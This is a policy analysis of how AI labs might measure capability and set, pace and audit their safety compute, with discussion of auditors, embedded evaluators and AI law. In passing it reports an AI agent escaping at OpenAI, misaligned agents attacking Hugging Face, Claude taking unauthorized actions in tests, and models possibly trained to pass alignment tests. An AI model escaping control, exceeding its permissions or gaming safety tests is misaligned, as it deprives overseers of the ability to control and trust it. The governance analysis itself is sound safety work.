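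The choice of text is a harder problem. OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase, and code is full of repeated phrases and closing brackets that are easy to predict. The same model would have a much higher loss on a novel. Even if labs used the same text, a lab that had trained on more similar text would have an advantage. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on datasets from different years. They considered it obvious that they couldn't compare these models by their loss on one fixed dataset, so they compared scores on ten simple tests instead. They also found that better data had contributed about three times as much to training efficiency as better model designs between 2019 and 2025, so differences in data are too large to ignore.

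According to oaoage, Kaplan allows a comparison of the curves' slopes. Faisal says more cautiously that it allows a comparison of their shapes, which is safer because the slope also depends on the text used to measure loss. Suppose a year's improvement lowers a model's loss from 1.0 to 0.9 on one lab's text and from 2.0 to 1.7 on another's. The second slope is three times as steep, although the model improved by the same amount. If progress then doubles in speed, the yearly falls become 0.2 and 0.6, so both labs would correctly see a doubling.

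Outsiders can therefore compare how much each lab has sped up relative to its own past, but not how fast the two labs are improving in absolute terms. Even the relative comparison works only if losses on the two texts rise and fall roughly in proportion. It will stop working as models approach the point where the only text they still get wrong is unpredictable.

To set a common limit on pretraining loss, labs would have to agree on a text to measure it on, keep that text out of everyone's training data, and report the results in the same units. They could agree on units quickly, but an outside body would probably have to hold the text to keep it secret from the companies whose models are tested on it.

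### What labs should use loss for

Kaplan would track overall capability together with how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to oaoage, he also wants to share data with OpenAI and other labs and to keep working with outside evaluators. He calls the evidence so far preliminary and circumstantial. Lorica similarly plans to watch how much of the model development work is done by AI and whether monitoring is improving.

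These measures are closer to the dangers themselves, but they are harder to produce and publish. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss curve would help competitors but published it anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own scores or explain why they were a poor measure, and four days later Kaplan did both.

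Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. Another METR employee, speaking personally, considered it much better than raw compute, because a lab that finds a more efficient training method gets a stronger model from the same chips. Loss would reflect that gain if it came in pretraining. Loss also avoids some of the problems of outside tests, since nobody has to pay experts to complete 100-hour tasks and today's models have not already reached the best possible score. Lorica notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

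Loss is most useful as an early warning inside a lab, because developers know it while a model is still in pretraining, before reinforcement learning and before anyone can test the finished system on real tasks. A lab could promise to start new safety projects and schedule more thorough tests when an internal model's loss falls by a certain amount. That would give the lab some of the lead time that a rule based only on finished models lacks.

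A commitment to add safety work only when pretraining loss falls is weak, because a lab could keep it and still miss a jump in abilities like the one from GPT-4o to o3. The commitment would need a second trigger based on the finished model's abilities, and safety work would start when either trigger was met. A lab that held its loss steady while doing more reinforcement learning would then still have to add safety work if its model's abilities rose enough.

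## Setting the amount: more safety work or slower capability growth

A lab that tracks its pretraining loss or its models' time horizons can learn when to add safety work, but not how much. It also needs a rule for how many chips and staff to assign at a given measurement, and rules that look equally sensible can give very different amounts.

### Four kinds of rule

A fixed share is the simplest rule. The best-known example is Bengio and colleagues' minimum of a third of research budgets. The rule has no capability score to game, and the safety budget grows with the lab. But the rule requires the same share from a lab whose models can do an hour's work as from one whose models can do a month's.

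Labs could instead raise the share in steps at capability thresholds, raise it continuously as models improve, or spend heavily at the start and let the share fall later. The table shows an invented version of each rule applied to a lab with 100 units of research compute, whose models have a time horizon of 27 hours. The lab's compute grows fourfold a year, and the time horizon grows about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months.

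| Rule | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: a third throughout | 33% (33 units) | 33% (133) | 33% (533) | 33% (2,133) |
| Steps: 10%, then 25% at a horizon of 170 hours and 50% at 2,000 hours | 10% (10) | 25% (100) | 50% (800) | 50% (3,200) |
| Rising: 6%, plus 3 points per doubling of the horizon | 6% (6) | 16% (64) | 26% (416) | 36% (2,304) |
| Early: 40%, falling by 10 points a year | 40% (40) | 30% (120) | 20% (320) | 10% (640) |

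The early rule cuts the safety share by three-quarters, but safety compute still grows 16-fold. The lab also gives up little, because the 40 units the rule takes today are less than 1 percent of the compute the lab will have in three years.

The step rule has the clearest triggers, but a lab whose model measures 165 hours has a strong reason not to find that it has reached the 170-hour threshold. The rising rule has no such thresholds, but it needs precise measurements at all times, and estimates of long time horizons are very imprecise.

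ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes a rising share based on Epoch's capabilities index. The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where safety often takes 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. The 205 comes from comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and from the worst AI attack so far at $3 to $6 billion, a gap of about seven doublings. If danger doubles every 5 index points, AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl about 36 points above GPT-6 Astra, which scores 169.

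ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison is also generous to AI, because engineers know which pumps and containment buildings to buy. Still, it is one of the few proposals that specifies both a share and a score. ptd considers 25 percent far too low for that point, since one forecast puts AI that outperforms top experts at 210.

### Why the choice of scale matters

Suppose a lab agrees that safety work should "keep pace with capabilities". Its safety share is currently 6 percent, and its compute and time horizon grow as in the table. For safety compute to grow as fast as the horizon, it must grow tenfold a year, while total research compute grows only fourfold. The safety share must therefore grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

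ptd notes that a doubling of the time horizon used to correspond to about 5 points on Epoch's index. At that rate, the same progress adds roughly 17 points a year, which is only a 10 percent increase from a score of 169. If safety compute grew in proportion to the score, it would fall far behind total compute.

| Safety compute grows in proportion to | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
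|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 6% | 15% | 38% | 96% |
| Index score | 6% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Both rows cover the same models. A lab that wanted to spend little on safety could promise to match the index and sound just as responsible.

The second row is also arbitrary, because the index has no natural zero. Epoch's formula uses only the gap between a model's ability and a test's difficulty, so Epoch could add 1,000 to every ability and difficulty score without changing any prediction. A budget proportional to the ability score would then hardly rise as models improved. A rule based on this index should specify how much to add to the budget per point gained, as the invented capability rule does for each doubling of the horizon.

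In the first row, capability research would get only 4 percent of compute by the third year. Even with a much larger total supply, that is 256 units, down from 990 the year before. Horizons would probably stop growing tenfold a year, so a rule written to increase safety work would end up slowing capability growth.

Slowing capability growth from the start would also let safety work keep pace. If horizons doubled every six months instead of every 3.6, they would grow fourfold a year, as fast as compute, and a constant 6 percent would be enough.

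### Gan's model of the three uses of compute

Neither scale measures how much a given amount of safety work reduces danger. Gan tries to calculate this for a single lab during the "takeoff period" between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts. This period lasts 18 months at full speed.

The lab divides its compute into a share x for capability research, s for safety research and i for customers:

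x + s + i = 1

Capability, F, goes from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. Its speed of growth is:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^½

K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F, and it rises tenfold over the period because better models do better research. The square root represents diminishing returns, so halving the lab's capability research slows progress at a given capability and date to 71 percent of its previous speed. The whole period then takes 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only 4.1 months because the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

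Each addition to the lab's safety knowledge reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab learns a lot by studying its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The danger in the model is that humans permanently lose control over AI. Part of this risk accumulates with every month that a lab runs capable AI systems, and part comes from each increase in capability, however slow. Slower capability growth increases the first part but leaves more time for safety knowledge to reduce both.

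With the baseline shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent for x, s and i, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan then lets the lab take compute from customers, as long as they lose no more than about two months of average service in total.

| How the lab divides its compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 percent to safety throughout | 75% |
| 14.8 percent to safety throughout | 58% |
| 25.8 percent to safety for the first 30 percent of capability growth, then 5 percent | 52% |
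| More than a third to safety at first, falling in stages to 5 percent by the halfway point | 51% |

Customers lose the same total amount of service in the last three rows, so the improvement from 58 to 51 percent comes from timing alone. Using compute for safety early takes less service from customers, because the lab has fewer chips and its models are less useful to them, and the resulting knowledge provides protection for nearly the whole period. Changing the share just once achieves almost all of the benefit, so a rule simple enough for people to follow could work nearly as well as a more complicated one.

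If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead, the best schedule reduces it to 14 percent. In both cases, the schedule removes nearly half of the accumulated danger.

### When capability research should pay

A lab can do the same safety work with compute taken from customers or from capability research, but only taking it from research slows capability growth. The slowdown gives safety researchers more time but delays better models and their benefits to customers.

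Gan's answer depends on whether the research chips can serve customers when the takeoff period ends. If they can all switch immediately, finishing early is valuable, so the compute for extra safety work should come from serving customers. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, delay does much less harm, and some of the compute should come from capability research too. With the baseline numbers, the answer changes when customers can use 63.5 percent of all compute after the period ends.

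The compute for extra safety work should also come from capability research when a lab already devotes most of its compute to that research. Because of diminishing returns, losing one percentage point of the lab's compute slows a large research program less than a small one. Gan puts the threshold at a research share of about 64 percent. Anthropic's accounts show that serving paying customers made up at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73 percent for research, model development, internal use and free users. On those figures, Anthropic should free compute for extra safety work by slowing capability research. That conclusion is uncertain because a large number of free users could put the true research share below 64 percent.

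A very large safety program is also a reason to take chips from capability research. Each further cut in service hurts customers more than the last, so once they have lost about 30 percent of their service, taking chips from research does less harm than cutting service further, even if every chip could later serve customers.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan's percentages are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example". The 18 months and the lower risk of 40 percent under strict regulation come from the same example. Gan treats the 40 percent as the effect of a twelve-month pause and uses it to work out how productive safety research must be, so Gan partly assumes the benefit of safety research.

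If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe is 97.9 percent at full speed and still 96.8 percent with a safety share of 14.5 percent throughout. If it is one and a half times as productive, the same share reduces the risk from 51 percent to 31 percent. Nobody has measured this productivity in the real world, so a lab can't use the model to choose between a share of 15 percent and one of 40 percent.

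The model also shows why matching time horizons may be the wrong goal. At a safety share of 5 percent, Gan's lab learns enough to halve the danger about every eight months. If danger doubled each time the horizon did, every 3.6 months, the lab would have to learn 2.2 times as fast to hold danger steady. By Gan's formula, that would take about 60 percent of all its compute, a very large share but one that stays constant. Whether the share has to keep rising depends on how safety knowledge reduces danger as well as on how fast models improve.

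Timing also depends on the model's assumption that a month of safety work is equally productive at every stage. The AI Futures Project thinks time late in the period is much more valuable because more capable AI can help with alignment. Gan calculates that safety's share could rise relative to customers' share only if safety work became more than three times as productive over the period. That could easily happen if AI takes over much of the research, so the case for spending early is weaker than it appears from the table.

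Spillover could also weaken the conclusion, since safety research that makes models more capable brings the danger closer. Gan tests a case in which each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute. With the safety share at 14.5 percent, the takeoff period ends only about a week earlier, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. Even if safety compute advanced capability as much as capability compute, the period would be less than a month shorter under Gan's equation.

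The case for more safety work therefore holds under moderate spillover. But Gan tested only constant shares, not the schedule that starts with more than a third of compute in safety, where spillover would be largest. The test also assumes that the safety work is real, and a lab that relabeled capability research as safety would get the spillover but no added protection.

### Making capability wait for safety

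Under the opposite kind of rule, a lab does as much safety work as it can and holds back capability until that work is good enough. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter in late July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

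Pacing means slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes it from a pause because developers could speed up when they were comfortable with their security and slow down when they weren't. He complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice.

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also persuaded him that equally misaligned but more capable agents could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed that labs admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because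 the others required other companies or governments.

Amodei went further on November 30, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs. It would also limit the use of AI to improve AI and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

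Anthropic also took two steps on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. By contrast, OpenAI had paused in September after an agent escaped. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period after training any model that "advances the frontier". During that time, the company won't use the model to make future models more capable.

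A waiting period slows a lab only by the difference between the new model's help and the old one's. If researchers would work 20 percent faster with the new model, a 14-day wait loses them 2.3 days, because they could have done the same work in 11.7 days with the new model. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose a week. The rule therefore has the largest effect when AI is improving itself fastest, which is also when a delay is most useful. A lab loses this time with each release, so more frequent releases mean more lost time.

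### How much delay is enough?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of such waiting periods. Amodei had suggested that the law start with waits of 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period, applied to every improved model | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
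|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The model's middle estimate, from a very wide range, is that a six-week pretraining delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be true, because the delay could cost Anthropic a good deal commercially and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

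Its main benefit may be the security and alignment work done in the meantime. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out. Another commenter replies that a false public claim of this kind would probably provoke a whistleblower.

Lifland's deeper objection is that the plan allows too little time. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If negotiations failed,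 he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

The disagreement is mainly about how hard alignment is, which neither capability scores nor compute logs can settle. A lab's estimate of that difficulty has a large effect on its budget. If it expects to need one extra year, it can treat slower capability growth as a temporary expense, but if it expects to need ten, it must plan to rely on revenue from models that improve slowly.

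### Slowing down by moving compute

The AI Futures Project proposes one rule that would both slow capability growth and expand safety research. Once AI could fully automate software engineering, labs would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. Safety would then get 25/30, or 83 percent, of research compute, compared with 6 percent at Anthropic.

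In Gan's equation, cutting capability research from 50 percent of compute to 5 percent extends the takeoff period from 18 months to about 33. However, the AI Futures Project assumes that spillover from so much safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute. That brings the effective total to 10 percent and shortens the period to about 28 months, removing a third of the extra time. Spillover matters far more here than in Gan's test because so little ordinary capability research remains.

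To discourage labs from hiding capability research in the safety share, the group would make them publish the code and results of all work done with that share, with limited exceptions. A lab that used its safety compute to find a better training method would pay for the research and then have to give the method to its competitors. However, a lab might also keep its best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a minimum safety share of perhaps 5 percent, adjust the publication rules until they worked, and only then raise the minimum to 25 percent.

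In a later version, Dean and Larsen focus on limiting capability research. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They expect that even this would not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

Compute shares are fairly easy to specify, but they may gain time at the wrong stage. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a constant limit gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak. In principle, it would rather have outside assessors limit the risk each company creates, for example to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Labs could then choose how to stay below the limit, whether by slowing down, adding monitoring or using safer but less efficient designs. This would be the best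 of these rules if anyone could measure the risk reliably. At present, assessors would mostly be guessing, and companies would press them for low estimates.

Another option is to limit pretraining loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider this good but worse than other pacing proposals.

### When chips aren't the bottleneck

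All these shares make sense only if safety researchers can make good use of more compute. Many may instead lack good ideas and experienced colleagues. If a team doesn't know which experiment to run, doubling its chips mostly produces more results that nobody has time to read.

In Gan's formula, raising the safety share from 5 percent to 14.8 percent speeds up learning by 36 percent if half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, but by only 7 percent if nine-tenths of it needs none. Slowing capability research still helps in the second case, because people get more time to think before each new level of capability arrives. Gan finds that any extra safety compute should then come from capability research, regardless of what customers could do with the chips later.

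The objection is therefore stronger against a large safety share than against safety investment in general. If the main constraint is a shortage of people, a lab should move staff from other work. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026 after Claude took unauthorized actions during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Measuring safety investment as a share of compute would have missed nearly all of this. But a product engineer can fix access controls much sooner than they can become a good alignment researcher, so such transfers help most with problems people already know how to solve.

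Compute can also replace some of the missing people. Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, and AI agents need compute to run safety experiments. Some safety work, such as monitoring agents, needs a lot of compute however many good ideas people have. A lab could reasonably start by spending more on people, then increase compute as its agents get better at research. It would need to decide when to do this separately for safety research, because agents that are good at speeding up training may be much worse at judging whether a model is honest.

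### Slowing down alone

A lab that slows down while its rivals continue may lose customers, staff and influence over how others build AI. Amodei relies on this influence in what he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. He thinks this strategy works better for the leading lab, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

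Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a lab can also lead by example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that this works to some extent. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's example encourages others to race toward superintelligence, and that this is a bad tradeoff if Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives illustrative numbers for the case against one lab stopping on its own. Suppose a lab believes things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it stays ahead and a 60 percent chance if a rival takes over. By its own estimate, stopping for good would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

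A short delay that adds a 10 percent risk of losing the lead is worthwhile if it raises the lab's own chance of success from 80 percent to a little over 82. That seems achievable if the delay is used to fix a known security problem. The weak point in this calculation is the 60 percent chance of success assumed for a rival, because every lab has a reason to think its rivals are more reckless than it is. If they all believe this, each can justify continuing without a delay, even though all of them would prefer a slower race.

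Under shared rules, a company that slows down falls less far behind the other companies covered. The rules don't cover Chinese labs, which the AI Futures Project estimates are 4 to 8 months behind American ones. It estimates that China would take longer than that to catch up if American companies stopped, about a year, because Chinese labs would have fewer new American models and methods to learn from. A slowdown could even lengthen the American lead if companies used the time to protect their models from theft. On these estimates, American companies could delay for several months and keep their lead, but not for the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary.

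For now, the group suggests a trial in which labs reserve 5 to 20 percent of all their compute for safety. In a lab where research takes 68 percent of compute, that would be about 7 to 29 percent of research compute. The lower end is only slightly more than Anthropic's estimate of its own safety share, and the upper end is close to the third that Bengio and colleagues wanted in 2024.

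## Auditors, disclosure and law

A lab that reserves a tenth of its compute for safety can easily keep that promise while it is ahead. The promise becomes harder to keep when a rival releases a better model and the reserved chips could help the lab catch up. The lab is then more likely to keep its commitment if people outside management can see a shortfall and someone can penalize the lab for it, whether the commitment was based on a goal or on a capability score.

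### Auditing compute

Dean and Larsen propose that an outside auditor verify a lab's compute logs and the breakdown it publishes about every two weeks, to make shortfalls visible. Each disclosure would also explain the method, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error rate.

The auditor has to check that the visible chips are doing what the lab claims and that the lab isn't using hidden chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing rule depends on both checks, including rules that don't mention compute. For example, to confirm that Anthropic is observing its 14-day wait before using a new model for research, an auditor would need to know what all of the company's chips are running.

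Dean and Larsen expect several kinds of misreporting. Executives could lie, or employees could hide work from them. A lab could also do research on computers that aren't counted, or classify capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about these last two because they can happen without deception, for instance when a team sincerely believes its project is mostly about safety. They want labs to state explicitly that they aren't doing either, which would give the chief executive and the board a reason to find out whether that is true.

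Dean and Larsen don't think the basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if labs were under strong pressure to cheat. Nobody has built such a system, and Dean and Larsen say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

An error of 6 percent matters more if it is a percentage of all the lab's compute than if it is a percentage of each figure. In the paper's example of a typical lab, capability research uses 64 of every 100 units of compute and safety research uses at most 4. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, an auditor could easily tell whether the lab had cut capability research from 64 units to 20, but couldn't rule out that it was doing no safety research. If the error is 6 percent of each figure, a measurement of 4 units for safety research would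 mean the true amount was between about 3.8 and 4.2.

The scheme is therefore better suited to limiting capability research than to enforcing a minimum for safety. An auditor could enforce a minimum by examining the safety projects one by one, since there are far fewer of them and the lab would want to show them off.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this access lets them observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to staff. They can also verify that Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments, which might include a promised amount of compute.

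Anthropic has started with six METR employees, who have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. OpenAI had embedded evaluators by November.

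METR can now publish more freely than it could under its older agreements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides which material belongs in them.

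METR may also disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and say whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. It used this right in its November assessment of research acceleration. Anthropic's reason, that the material could help other developers, is sensible, but it could apply to almost any detailed figure about compute. A public audit of a lab's safety share would need an agreement that the share can't be redacted.

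Who pays the evaluators is still unsettled. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Accenture is paid, unlike METR. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. In October it wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that one client's fees probably don't make it dependent, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

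Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Spread evenly, $1 billion would be $200 million a year, or about half a percent of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo, which tests models for deception, proposes that developers make specific safety claims that evaluators could try to disprove.

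In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature, mainly because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A lab may even have trained its models to do well on the alignment tests it reports.

Her objection applies much less to compute. An auditor with the logs and an agreed definition of safety research can check a claim that 6 percent of research compute went to safety, while a claim that catastrophic risk is low still depends heavily on judgment. The compute audit could start now, although it would show only how much safety work a lab did, not how good the work was.

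### State and European law

California, New York and the European Union all have laws that cover frontier models. Whether a lab must comply depends mainly on how much compute was used to train a model and, in the two American states, also on revenue. In none of the three does it depend on the lab's stated goals.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
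| Who has to comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties require revenue above $500 million | Same basic thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Role of tested capability | None in deciding who is covered | None in deciding who is covered | The European Commission can add models based on their capabilities or reach |
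| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Is a lab's own framework enforceable? | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through a voluntary code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Required amount of safety work | None | None | No fixed amount; the code calls for appropriate resources |

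Under these rules, Lab A would have the same duties as any other frontier lab if its models and sales were large enough, even if it called itself a product company. Lab B's announcement about superintelligence wouldn't bring it under the American laws if it had little revenue or hadn't yet trained a large model.

Compute is only a stand-in for danger. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that unclear rules about what to count create loopholes, and that badly chosen rules could discourage companies from reducing risk. Suppose training a model has taken 9.8 × 10^25 operations and further safety training would take 0.4 × 10^25. If the additional operations count, the safety training pushes the model over California's threshold, so the developer has a reason to skip it. This incentive matters mainly to smaller companies, since the leading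 labs are already covered.

The case for using compute anyway is that a regulator can apply it before knowing what to test for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities nobody has seen in existing ones.

SB 53 comes closest to making a developer's promises binding. Large developers must publish a framework that also covers how they manage risks from using models internally. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. A developer may change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which could help with the hidden misreporting that worries Dean and Larsen.

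If a lab committed in its SB 53 framework to a safety share of at least 10 percent, or to one that rose with a capabilities index, California could enforce that commitment. No lab has to include either one. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs start by publishing their compute figures in the framework, because a false figure would then have legal consequences.

Labs have become careful about what they put in documents that the law can enforce. OpenAI kept its stricter rules separate from its SB 53 framework. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose criticisms appear in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says Anthropic was the first to add a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, and that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. That is a fair reason for a lab that expects to revise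 its methods, but the arrangement leaves the more demanding promises outside the document that California can most directly enforce.

The American penalties are also tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. Suppose a lab could save $200 million by doing less safety work than its framework promises, and had a 20 percent chance of being caught. Fines would have to exceed $1 billion to make cheating unprofitable. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, that would take more than a thousand violations.

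Under the EU's formula, a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, which is large enough to affect its decisions. A US state can also use other laws against a lab. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, California seeks an injunction as well as penalties. A court order restricting what OpenAI could train or release might cost the company far more than any fine under SB 53.

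The European code of practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply with the AI Act's general duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way. Signatories promise to write and follow a safety framework, and in many cases to bring in independent outside evaluators.

The code also comes closer than anything else in these regimes to a rule about safety investment. It requires companies to give the people responsible for managing systemic risk appropriate resources, explicitly including staff, money and compute. European regulators could use this requirement to ask a lab what it spends and why that is enough. But they would have trouble proving that 6 percent was too little, since nobody has established what share would be appropriate.

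### The federal government

The United States has no comparable federal law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

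The accord is voluntary, so it applies only to companies that signed it, whatever their models can do. A company that broke its promise to work with outside auditors would mostly risk embarrassment. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is a little harsh, since inviting auditors in is more than self-policing, but the companies still choose the auditors.

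The debate in Congress includes a bill called the Frontier Act and a variation drafted by Anthropic, which leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's version stronger in some respects and weaker in others. It would override so much state law that he isn't sure passing it would be better than passing nothing. Calvin objects that it would also set an extremely high bar for the federal government to block a company's systems. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

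If Congress overrode SB 53 with rules that didn't hold companies to their own frameworks, a safety share written into one of those frameworks would become a voluntary promise again. Congress could avoid this by copying California's enforcement clause into the federal law, and still achieve most of what supporters of a single law usually want, which is to spare companies from following fifty different sets of rules.

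The legislation Amodei proposed at the end of November would tie obligations more closely to what AI can do than existing law does, but so far it is a set of principles, not a bill. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so the drafts now in circulation may change a good deal.

### What a company tells its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public faces a different kind of liability. Anthropic filed its registration statement (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in October 2026.

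Once a company's registration statement takes effect, people who bought the shares can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the document was false about something important to investors, or misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show they investigated with reasonable care. Because they risk their own money and reputations, they are likely to ask for evidence before approving a figure about safety compute.

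Suppose a company claims in its registration statement that it spends 10 percent of its research compute on safety, but the real figure is 3 percent. If it sold 100 million shares and the price fell by $5 when the truth came out, investors could claim up to $500 million, which is 500 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

A vague goal carries much less legal risk than a specific number, because American courts often treat statements such as "we are committed to safety" as too general for investors to rely on. A specific number is easier to prove false. Securities law therefore gives measured commitments more force than stated goals, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove the numbers.

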